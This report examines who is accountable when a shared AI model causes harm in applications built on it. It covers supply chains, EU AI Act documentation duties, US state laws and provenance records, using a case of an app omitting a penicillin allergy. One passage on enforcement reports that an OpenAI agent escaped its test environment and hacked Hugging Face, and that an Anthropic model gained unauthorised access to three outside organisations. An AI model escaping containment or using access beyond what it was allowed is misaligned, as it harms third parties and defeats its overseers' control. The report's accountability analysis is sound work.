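# Holding the developer of a shared AI model accountable for harms in applications built on it

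## How one model reaches many applications, and where responsibility gets lost

A general-purpose AI model is a program that one company trains on a very large body of data and many other companies adapt to their own uses. Most AI products now contain the work of several organisations (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, *AI Supply Chains*, 2025). When such a product harms someone, the cause may lie with the company that sold it, with the organisation that used it, or with a choice about data, training or release that the model's developer made, perhaps years earlier.

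Holding the developer accountable requires tracing the harm back to a choice the developer made, using records, preserved evidence and technical tests. It then requires showing that the choice has legal consequences, for instance because it was negligent or made a product defective. An injured person can fail at either stage.

### The chain behind one application

Hopkins and colleagues use the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model, which produces text. The app's maker adapts that model with records from two unrelated hospitals, and a clinic buys the finished app. This chain involves five organisations, and others may have supplied computing power or earlier datasets.

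The company that trains and releases the model is the upstream developer. The base model is that company's model before anyone further along the chain changes it. The app's maker is a downstream developer, a company that modifies a base model or builds an application on it. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished application to use.

A downstream developer can shape a base model in two main ways. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data, here the hospital records. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the application gives the model before the user's input, such as an instruction to list every medicine the patient mentions. In this report, a development decision is a choice the upstream developer made about data, training, testing or release. A deployment failure is harmful or faulty behaviour of an application in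 real use.

| Stage | Who controls it here | A choice that could matter later |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Upstream developer | Which medical texts go in and which stay out |
| Training | Upstream developer | What kinds of answer the training rewards |
| Testing and release | Upstream developer | Whether a known weakness delays the release, and whether customers hear of it |
| Fine-tuning | App maker, with two hospitals' records | Whose notes serve as the pattern for a good summary |
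| System prompt | App maker | How short a summary must be |
| Deployment | Clinic | Whether a doctor checks each summary |

The table simplifies real supply chains. Many downstream developers send text to the upstream developer's servers through a programming interface (an API) and get text back, without ever holding a copy of the model. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes this arrangement. The upstream developer therefore keeps running the model after the sale and can change it. Some upstream developers also host their customers' fine-tuning or sell applications themselves, so one company may occupy several rows of the table.

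### Four questions about one injury

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, and the app's summary lists no allergies. A second doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient ends up in hospital. People will ask who is responsible, but "responsible" can mean at least four different things.

One difficulty is identifying the cause of a harm. Suppose a clinic's AI-generated summary leaves out a patient's allergy and the patient is injured. Perhaps the base model tends to drop details from long conversations. Perhaps nearly all the hospital notes used for fine-tuning ended with a stock line about no known allergies, and the model learned to add it by default. The system prompt may have capped summaries at a hundred words, and the clinic may have told its doctors not to bother checking them. Several of these can be true at once, and fixing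 any one of them might have prevented the injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, technological accidents seldom come from a single error, and computers can obscure the link between a person's actions and their consequences.

Fault is narrower than causation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating blame as causation plus faulty action. The two hospitals may have helped to cause the missing allergy by supplying ordinary notes, but it is hard to see what they did wrong. The upstream developer's fault depends largely on what it knew. It is more at fault if its own testers had found the model's weakness before release than if no test of the time would have caught it.

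Liability determines who must pay or face some other legal consequence, and that need not be whoever was most to blame. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may hold an actor accountable because of its wealth, its ability to explain or its place in a hierarchy, even if it did not directly cause the harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) cites a case in which the US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting robocalls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, regardless of who had generated it.

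Accountability also includes a duty to explain. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which an accountable actor owes an explanation to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose sanctions. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the patient's lawyer. In the penicillin case, the upstream developer might owe the patient no money and still be the only party able to say what went into the training data. People who think only about compensation tend to overlook this duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that writers often conflate responsibility with liability.

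Keeping the questions separate matters because evidence on one does little to answer the others. If the base model drops the allergy in a test even without the fine-tuning, that is evidence that the base model caused the omission, but it leaves open whether the upstream developer was careless.

### Why tracing is hard

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. She thought computing was especially prone to this problem because groups write most software and often include components that someone else wrote. Cooper and colleagues revisit the three other barriers to accountability she identified: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and software companies claim ownership of their products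 while denying liability for them.

In 1996 the people who built a system mostly belonged to one firm or one team. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the work is now divided among separate organisations, each of which controls its own component and provides it to the others as a service. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and contains no new data, but its central idea is useful. This is the "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a given firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but very little beyond that. The upstream developer does not know that a clinic is using its model to record allergies. The clinic has no access to the model and little or no information about how it was trained and tested. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both ends of the chain to assess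 the risk reliably.

The chain also changes. The upstream developer may update the model, and data can take a different route depending on the input. An investigator who arrives a month after the penicillin incident may be examining a different system from the one involved.

Contracts add to the problem. Cobbe and colleagues report that providers' standard terms disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services but reserve the right to change or withdraw those services at will. Small customers usually can't negotiate these terms. Such service agreements continue the ownership without liability that Nissenbaum described in the era of shrink-wrapped licences.

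Warnings about a weakness may also never reach the people who need them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Firms keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Some do not realise they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when two firms' work is combined, so neither firm could have found them alone. This third reason makes it hardest to assign fault, because each firm can truthfully report that its own part passed its tests.

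Even if every document were available, a technical obstacle would remain. Hopkins and colleagues contrast connecting Lego bricks, which can still be told apart afterwards, with blending ingredients into a soup. Fine-tuning is much more like making soup, because it produces a new model in which the effects of the base model and of the hospital records are difficult to separate.

They also state the point formally. Let *v* be the finished model, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on its ancestors (the models and datasets it came from), and *h* the process that produces each component from its immediate sources. The chain is non-modular when two different sets of processes, (*h_v*, *h_a*₁, *h_a*₂, …) and (*h′_v*, *h′_a*₁, *h′_a*₂, …), yield a finished model with the same behaviour. In the penicillin case, a forgetful base model with careful fine-tuning and a good base model with careless fine-tuning could give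 identical summaries. An investigator could not tell from the summaries alone which had happened, and would also need something like a copy of the base model or a reliable lineage (the record of a model's ancestors).

Hidden overlaps between datasets make the history even harder to reconstruct. Suppose some of the hospitals' notes had already been in the upstream developer's training data. The finished model might then be overconfident on that kind of note, and the app maker, unaware of the overlap, would have no reason to watch for it. Explanations can also become less reliable along the chain. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool whose maker could not examine the outside models it relied on, so it had to build its explanations on those the other providers supplied. The explanations became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider.

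*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which few firms keep robust records and each can plausibly blame another. This most obviously hurts the injured patient, but it can also hurt the app maker, which may have to answer to its customers for a defect it did not create and cannot repair.

### Where engineers place responsibility

Responsibility gets lost partly through contracts and partly because the people who build AI systems tend to see it as lying elsewhere. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 of these people, mostly for about an hour each. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to firms with more than 100,000 workers, as well as university researchers and open-source contributors. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do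 harm, but they almost always thought that preventing it was the job of someone else in the supply chain.

The reasons varied with people's position in the chain. One engineer far upstream compared the work to building machinery that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels, and saw no way to prevent the harm from there: "I didn't make the gun." Midway along the chain, an engineer who built machine translation demonstrations from existing components left bias to the next engineer and final responsibility to the client who deployed the service. Further down, a technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users. People closer to the user were not reliably more willing to take responsibility for preventing harm.

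Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the ordinary engineering practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the others. Modularity is a good way to write software, but it also leads people to think that whatever lies outside their module is not their concern. They also found that several teams treated ethics assessments and model cards (short documents that describe a model's uses and limits) as low-status chores, and that some handed them to contractors. An investigator tracing a harm would later want to rely on these documents.

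The interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals. They also took place before the rush to build products on large language models. A separate study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found much the same attitudes among its respondents, who were committed to preventing harm but still passed the main responsibility to their users. There were exceptions in the 2022 interviews. One team had removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector into a tool for identifying people. The team knew that a determined customer could get around this, but an upstream developer can take this kind of step without controlling every use.

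### One flaw, many applications

A mistake in the base model can affect every application that uses it, unlike a mistake in the clinic's procedures, which affects the clinic's patients. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition service that performs poorly on some demographic groups. Every application that relies on the service inherits the bias, and the application's developers may not notice until it behaves oddly. Hopkins and colleagues point out that developers may also have no way to reverse the effects of an upstream change except by switching to another supplier.

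Nobody has a full count of how many applications depend on the same few models, but Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) give the best recent approximation in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for business relationships involving 36 large model providers, collected more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom. The part of the network that concerns AI models contains 1,204 companies, and the best-connected tenth of them hold 84.6% of the ties. By a standard index, the ties are about as concentrated as they would be in a network of 28 equally connected companies. If one counts only supply relationships, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI.

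These figures measure publicly reported ties, not market share or numbers of users. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their search began with the big model companies and so was bound to find them at the centre, but they add that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. They checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in every detail. They could no longer check the source for four of the other five.

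The network also shows how quickly a base model can become hard to trace. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service. Someone harmed by an application that gets its model this way might sue the application's maker without ever learning who developed the model.

Models from different developers can also share flaws, because the developers share suppliers. The same dataset lists Scale AI, a data-labelling company, as having prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Text that one model wrote can also end up in the training data of later models. Counting business ties does not show how often rival models make the same mistakes. Measuring that would require putting the same questions to many models and checking how often their wrong answers agree. Shared training data can make it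 harder to trace a fault to its source. If two medical apps from different makers both omit patients' penicillin allergies, the likely explanation is a common base model, but a common source of training data could produce the same pattern.

### The case for looking downstream

Many people would say this puts too much responsibility on the upstream developer. A general model has no fixed purpose, so its developer cannot test it for every use that thousands of customers will think up. If the model's weights (the numbers set by training) are free to download, the developer may never hear of most of those uses. The app maker decided to use the model to summarise medical visits, and could have tested it on a few hundred conversations that mention allergies. The clinic could have made doctors confirm the allergy list. Either precaution would probably have been simpler than anything the upstream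 developer could have done, which is the core of the economic argument for placing duties downstream.

This view has good support, including from writers who want more accountability from upstream developers. Cobbe and colleagues accept that providers cannot properly account for risks in contexts they know nothing about. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, write that the organisations using AI have the fullest understanding of how they will use it. Percy and Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, would extend accountability to end users as well, because language models behave unpredictably after deployment.

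The argument is strongest where the harm comes from the choice of use. If the clinic had kept its medical records with a tool made for writing marketing copy, few people would blame the tool's developer. The argument is much weaker when the model had a defect from the start that no customer could see. Cobbe and colleagues objected to the draft of the EU's AI Act on this ground. They argued that a customer who put a model to an unintended purpose could become answerable for how someone else had trained and tested it, while the company that trained it faced no obligations.

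Reed and colleagues take a middle position. They would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold those further up the chain to account according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems right but demanding, since somebody has to establish those facts for each firm. The app maker in the penicillin case may insist that it tested as carefully as anyone could expect. To judge that claim, a court would want to know what the upstream developer's tests had shown about long conversations, and whether the developer had told the app maker.

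## What the law requires developers to document and pass on

Where an upstream developer sells its model partly determines whether its test results are put in writing and who may read them. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It calls the upstream developer the "provider" of a model and the app maker the "provider" of the system built on it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin with Article 53, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them.

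The European Commission's text of Article 53 requires an upstream developer to keep a technical file for the authorities, give information to downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The copyright policy has little to do with tracing a harm, but the other three matter a good deal.

### Who may see what

The technical file covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The developer must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11*, lists the minimum contents, which may vary with "the size and risk profile of the model". The most useful item for tracing a harm is the description of the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. The file must also explain how the developer obtained and selected its data and how it checked for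 unsuitable sources and bias. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also include their evaluation strategies and describe any adversarial testing.

Downstream developers get less documentation. Annex XII requires a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also requires information on the technical means of integrating the model, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. Under Article 53, the documents must also give a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

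Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models for the Commission, and it was published in July 2025. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines both annexes and shows who is entitled to see each item. Companies that sign this part of the Code also agree to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, which matters when a harm comes to light long after an update. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

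| Information | Public, including an injured person | Downstream developer | AI Office and national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence | No duty | Yes | On request |
| Architecture and number of parameters | No duty | Yes | On request |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Only what is in the summary | Yes, in general terms | On request, in more detail |
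| Capabilities and limitations | No duty | Yes, subject to trade secrets | On request |
| Testing process and evaluation results | No duty | Not on the list | On request |
| Key design choices and the reasons for them | No duty | No duty | On request |
| Computing power and energy used in training | No duty | No duty | On request |

"No duty" means that the developer may withhold the information, though some developers publish it anyway. The row on testing is awkward for the app maker because Annex XII entitles it to learn the longest conversation the model can accept, but does not list test results showing how much the model forgets in a long conversation. To get those results, the app maker would have to argue that without them it lacks a "good understanding" of the model's limitations. That argument is reasonable, but an upstream developer could answer it with a one-sentence warning that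 the model may omit details.

### The public summary of training data

The summary is the only one of these documents that a patient can read without permission. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its form. The developer must cover every stage of training, from initial training on web text to later fine-tuning, and must describe public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, data from its own users and synthetic data (text or images that another model produced). The developer must also list the top 10% of scraped internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5%, or the top 1,000 domains.

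The Commission deliberately limited what the summary must contain. Developers need not disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources, and they report the total amount of each kind of data by choosing one of three very broad ranges. They must name a private dataset obtained from a third party only if it is already publicly known; otherwise a general description is enough. The AI Office will not check the training data work by work. If some of the hospital notes in the penicillin case had already reached the upstream developer through a data broker, the summary could be entirely correct without alerting the app maker to the overlap.

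It is more useful for tracing one model to another. A developer that trained its model on the output of another general-purpose model must name that model if it is on the market. An investigator could use this to explain why apps built on different models share a flaw.

### Open models and companies that modify them

Article 53 exempts some open models from both the technical file and the documents for downstream developers. To qualify, a model must have a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, and every developer must still publish the training summary. The exemption makes some sense because an investigator who has the weights can run the model and test it directly. However, the weights do not contain the reasons for a design choice, and the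 Act may not require anyone to record those reasons for a smaller open model.

A company that fine-tunes a model has also made development choices of its own. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative test based on computing power. If *C*₀ is the number of operations used to train the original model and *C*ₘ the number used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

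*C*ₘ > *C*₀ / 3.

If a modifier cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model (*C*₀), it compares the compute used for the modification (*C*ₘ) with a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and with a third of 10²³ if it does not.

Few application makers will come close to this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Fine-tuning all of a model leaves the parameter count unchanged, so only the token counts need comparing. Suppose the upstream developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, which puts the threshold at a third of that, or 5 trillion. An app maker that fine-tuned once through 100,000 visit notes of 2,000 tokens each would use 200 million tokens, or 1/25,000 of the threshold.

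The test is easy to apply and spares small firms paperwork they could hardly complete, but it is a poor guide to who changed the model's behaviour. Those 200 million tokens could be what taught the model to write "no known allergies" at the end of every summary, yet the app maker would owe no documents under Article 53 for using them. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to report only the training content it added, but must name the model it started from.

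### Article 25 and the duty to pass on known failures

Article 25 applies further down the chain, to "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain uses in hiring, education and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The test does not depend on computing power. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider's assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

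The European Commission's text of Article 25 includes amendments made in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI. When a new company takes over the provider's role under that article, the original provider must now, where relevant to compliance, supply technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give targeted access for testing. An investigator would ask for very similar things. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a line in the terms of use may be enough.

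A separate paragraph of the Act covers an upstream developer that supplies only a model. The developer and the maker of the high-risk system must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. The omnibus added AI models to this paragraph by name, and a developer that releases a general-purpose model under an open-source licence is still bound by it. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the Act hardly specifies what the contract must contain, beyond a reference to the state of the art. He also describes chains in which such a contract is unlikely. An app maker that reaches a model through a cloud company may have no agreement with the model's developer, and the provider of a web service that an AI agent calls while running may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk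 system.

Article 25 might not apply to the penicillin app at all. Software for medical care generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the maker of a tool that only transcribes and summarises would probably argue that the tool is not such a device.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025, so an application may be built on an older model that has no Article 53 documents yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the omnibus did not roll back anything already in force.

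The high-risk rules have been postponed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duty in Article 25 to disclose failure modes does not apply until then. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. By October, the Commission had not asked for technical standards for general-purpose models, and only such standards would give a developer a legal presumption that it had complied.

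CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the same company made both the system and its underlying model. If a different company built the system, a national authority will usually supervise it while the AI Office supervises the model, and someone has to combine the files from both.

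The first known test of these powers involves OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said, without naming the companies, that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

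The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The dispute in these cases is about the Act's exemption for research. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, though it does cover testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Lawyers have argued that the two incidents are exempt because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The answer matters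 beyond these two companies because most of the decisions an injured person would want to trace are made before release. Even if the lawyers are right, a developer must describe the training and testing in the technical file once the model is on the market. But the AI Office might lose the power to question laboratory conduct that is not recorded in the file.

### American state laws

No federal law in the United States requires anything comparable, and the main state laws each cover a different piece of the problem.

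California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of it. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from omitting a patient's penicillin allergy falls far below that threshold, so the developer could comply without mentioning how its model handles long conversations.

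AB 2013, another California law in force since the same day, requires something closer to the EU's training summary. A developer of generative AI available to Californians must post a high-level description of its datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain personal information, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law covers more downstream developers than Article 53 because it counts fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does as a modification. The app maker whose fine-tuning was 25,000 times too small to meet the EU test might therefore have to describe its hospital notes in California. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

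New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to resemble SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A 2024 Colorado law would instead require developers of high-risk systems to give deployers summaries of the training data, known limitations and how they tested for discrimination. Of the four, it is the closest to a duty to warn the next company in the chain. But the state first postponed it to June 2026, and legislators then reconsidered it, aiming for narrower rules on automated decisions. Anyone relying on it will need to check which text applied on the date of the harm.

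### What developers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the leading developers made public before most of these rules could have an effect. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company names its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether it publishes a log of changes to the model. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered the information, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

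The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to reach the top. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers, possibly because business customers ask for documents and get them.

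The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The sharp drop in 2025 may be partly because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators that year, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. An injured person has to connect how a model was developed to the harm that followed, and information is missing on both. Companies disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well on a medical test and still do badly with a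 new patient, so good results are weaker evidence that the developer took care than they appear.

The index counts only public disclosure, so a developer with a low score might still share a lot of information privately with its customers or the AI Office. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly on downstream matters such as usage policies, but that may be because careful companies are more likely to sign.

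### Whether the documents could link a failure to a decision

The patient in the penicillin case can read the training summary and learn that the model was trained on web pages, licensed text and perhaps some medical material. But nothing in it would connect the omission of her allergy to a choice that anyone made.

The app maker is somewhat better off. It can compare the description of the training data with its own use and notice, for example, that the developer mentions no long spoken conversations, which would give it a reason to run tests. If the high-risk rules come to apply to it, it could also demand a list of known failure modes, which could resolve much of the dispute over fault. An entry reading "omits details from long transcripts", dated before release, would show that the upstream developer knew about the problem. A missing entry would prove much less, because the developer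 may never have tested for it.

An authority with the full technical file could learn more, perhaps that the developer rewarded short answers in training because users preferred them, and that testers had noted some loss of detail. For models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice adds a record of who inside the company was responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risks, and describe the assignment in their safety frameworks. But these roles concern large-scale dangers, so the people who hold them would probably never have heard about an omitted allergy.

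Even the full file has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the developer writes it and decides how much detail is adequate, so the description of "key design choices" could run to a few pages or several hundred. Second, the file describes the model as a whole. It can show that the developer rewarded brevity and that the model omits details, but not that the reward caused the omissions. Showing that requires experiments on the model itself, and records precise enough to identify which data and which earlier model went into the version that failed.

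### Trade secrets

Developers have a serious objection to disclosing more. The choice and mixing of training data is a large part of what distinguishes one model from another, and a rival could easily copy it if it were published. Schnurr, whose paper came out of a project that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, also worries that upstream developers may refuse to serve high-risk fields if they find their duties to share information uncertain or excessive. Those fields include medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

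The usual reply is that developers can keep information from competitors without keeping it from everyone. The AI Act already requires them to disclose a little to the public, more to customers and the most to the authorities, who must keep what they receive confidential. California's SB 53 takes a cruder approach, allowing a developer to black out trade secrets in what it publishes but requiring it to keep the full text for five years. IBM's score of 95 also suggests that some of the secrecy is habit, though IBM may have less to lose because it competes less directly than OpenAI or Google to build the most capable models.

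Tiered access addresses developers' fear of copying better than their fear that documents written for a regulator will be used in a lawsuit. A developer worried about lawsuits may record fewer doubts, which would make its file less useful to everyone. The best protection is probably to require specific entries, such as dated test results, instead of a general account that lawyers can edit to play down problems.

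The present tiers also give an injured person no more access than the general public, however strong her case. The AI Office may have the file that could help her, but its duty of confidentiality applies to her as much as to a competitor. She will generally need a court order to read the file.

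## Technical records that link a model to its data and its parent models

Even the full technical file that the AI Act requires describes a model only in general terms. Someone investigating the missing penicillin allergy would want to know which version of the app the clinic was running, which base model it came from, what data went into each, and who approved the release. Engineers keep several kinds of record that contain some of this information, but none contains all of it. Most of them began as tools for ordinary software or for a laboratory's own convenience.

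Developers have to make these records as they work, because training involves too much randomness for someone to rebuild the model later and see how it was made. With ordinary software, someone who has the source code can usually do this. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that the log a developer keeps during training is the only authoritative account of where a model came from. Tests can sometimes recover part of a lost lineage, but they are a poor substitute for the log.

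### What the records contain

A model card describes a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, how its makers collected it and any biases they know of. People usually write both by hand for a particular release. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced a huge public collection of links to captioned images, includes a datasheet. In it, the dataset's makers warned that a model trained on the data could reinforce harmful stereotypes if a company deployed it without further curation, and they authorised only academic use. But a datasheet can contain only what its writers know, and more than a year passed before a researcher reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

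An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's components. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation. Both started with ordinary software and later added fields for models and datasets. SPDX can connect a model to a dataset through a relationship named "trainedOn", and CycloneDX can include a model card and list a component's ancestors. A company with such a list for each product could search them all for a faulty dataset in seconds, but compiling the lists is harder. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it depended on 11,508 further software packages, not counting models or data. They also object that bills of materials, like model cards, describe individual items without connecting one organisation's records to another's.

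A provenance graph records how one item led to another. The usual standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It describes entities, such as datasets and models; activities, such as training runs; and agents, the people or organisations responsible. In PROV's terms, a training run "used" a dataset, and a model "wasGeneratedBy" the run. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, present a software library that writes such a graph while a model trains. It records the input and output files, the settings, and measurements such as training error and power consumption. They report that most other tools save this information in proprietary formats, which makes it hard to join two companies' records.

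A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely. A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular key vouched for that fingerprint.

An audit trail is a dated log of events and decisions over a model's life. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose an append-only version, to which people can add entries but in which they can't quietly alter old ones. A common way to achieve this is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

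*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Editing entry 40 changes its hash, *h*₄₀, and every hash after it. A company could still rewrite the log from entry 40 onward, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider.

Applied to the penicillin case, the six kinds of record would provide rather different evidence.

| Record | What it might show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The upstream developer warned that its model loses details in long conversations | Whether the app used that version of the model |
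| Datasheet | Nearly all the hospital notes end with a stock line about allergies | Whether the app maker trained on all of them |
| Bill of materials | The app contains a particular base model and a model trained on the notes | How the app maker combined them |
| PROV graph | A particular training run used the notes and produced the app's model | Why the app maker chose those notes |
| Hash and signature | The clinic had the same file that the app maker signed | How the app maker produced the file |
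| Audit trail | A named manager approved the release despite a failed test | Anything that nobody logged |

### Tracing backward and forward

Suppose that fine-tuning on hospital notes made the app's model worse at ordinary conversation. To repair this, the app maker averages the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original base model, which produces a merged model. The lineage then has four steps:

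- The upstream developer trains base model *B* on web dataset *W*.
- The app maker fine-tunes *B* on dataset *N*, the hospital notes, to get model *F*.
- It averages *B* and *F* to get merged model *M*.
- It combines *M* with a system prompt to make application *A*.

To find the source of the missing allergy, an investigator starts at *A* and follows every step in the graph backward. This gives the system prompt and the ancestors {*M*, *F*, *B*, *N*, *W*}. Any of them could be the source, so the investigator still has to test them. If another company's product, built directly on *B*, also drops allergies, the investigator would test *B* and *W* first, because they are the only ancestors the two products share.

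Merging complicates the search because a merged model inherits from every model that went into it. Hobbyists often merge several strangers' models, each with its own ancestors, and an investigator who overlooks one parent may miss the source.

Forward tracing starts from a known fault. If the stock line in *N* is the cause, the fault may have reached *F*, *M*, *A* and every clinic that uses the app. The app maker can probably list all of these. If the cause lies in *W*, the fault may also have reached every other product built on *B*, and the app maker will have no record of those. Forward tracing is generally harder than backward tracing because a model's ancestors are fixed once training ends, while anyone with a copy can create a new descendant at any time without telling anybody.

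A model's name is not a reliable way to trace its data or its parent models. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run and keep the original name, even though compression can change the model's answers. A hash can distinguish the compressed file from the original, but an app maker that uses an API has no file to hash and must rely on the upstream developer to report which version produced each answer.

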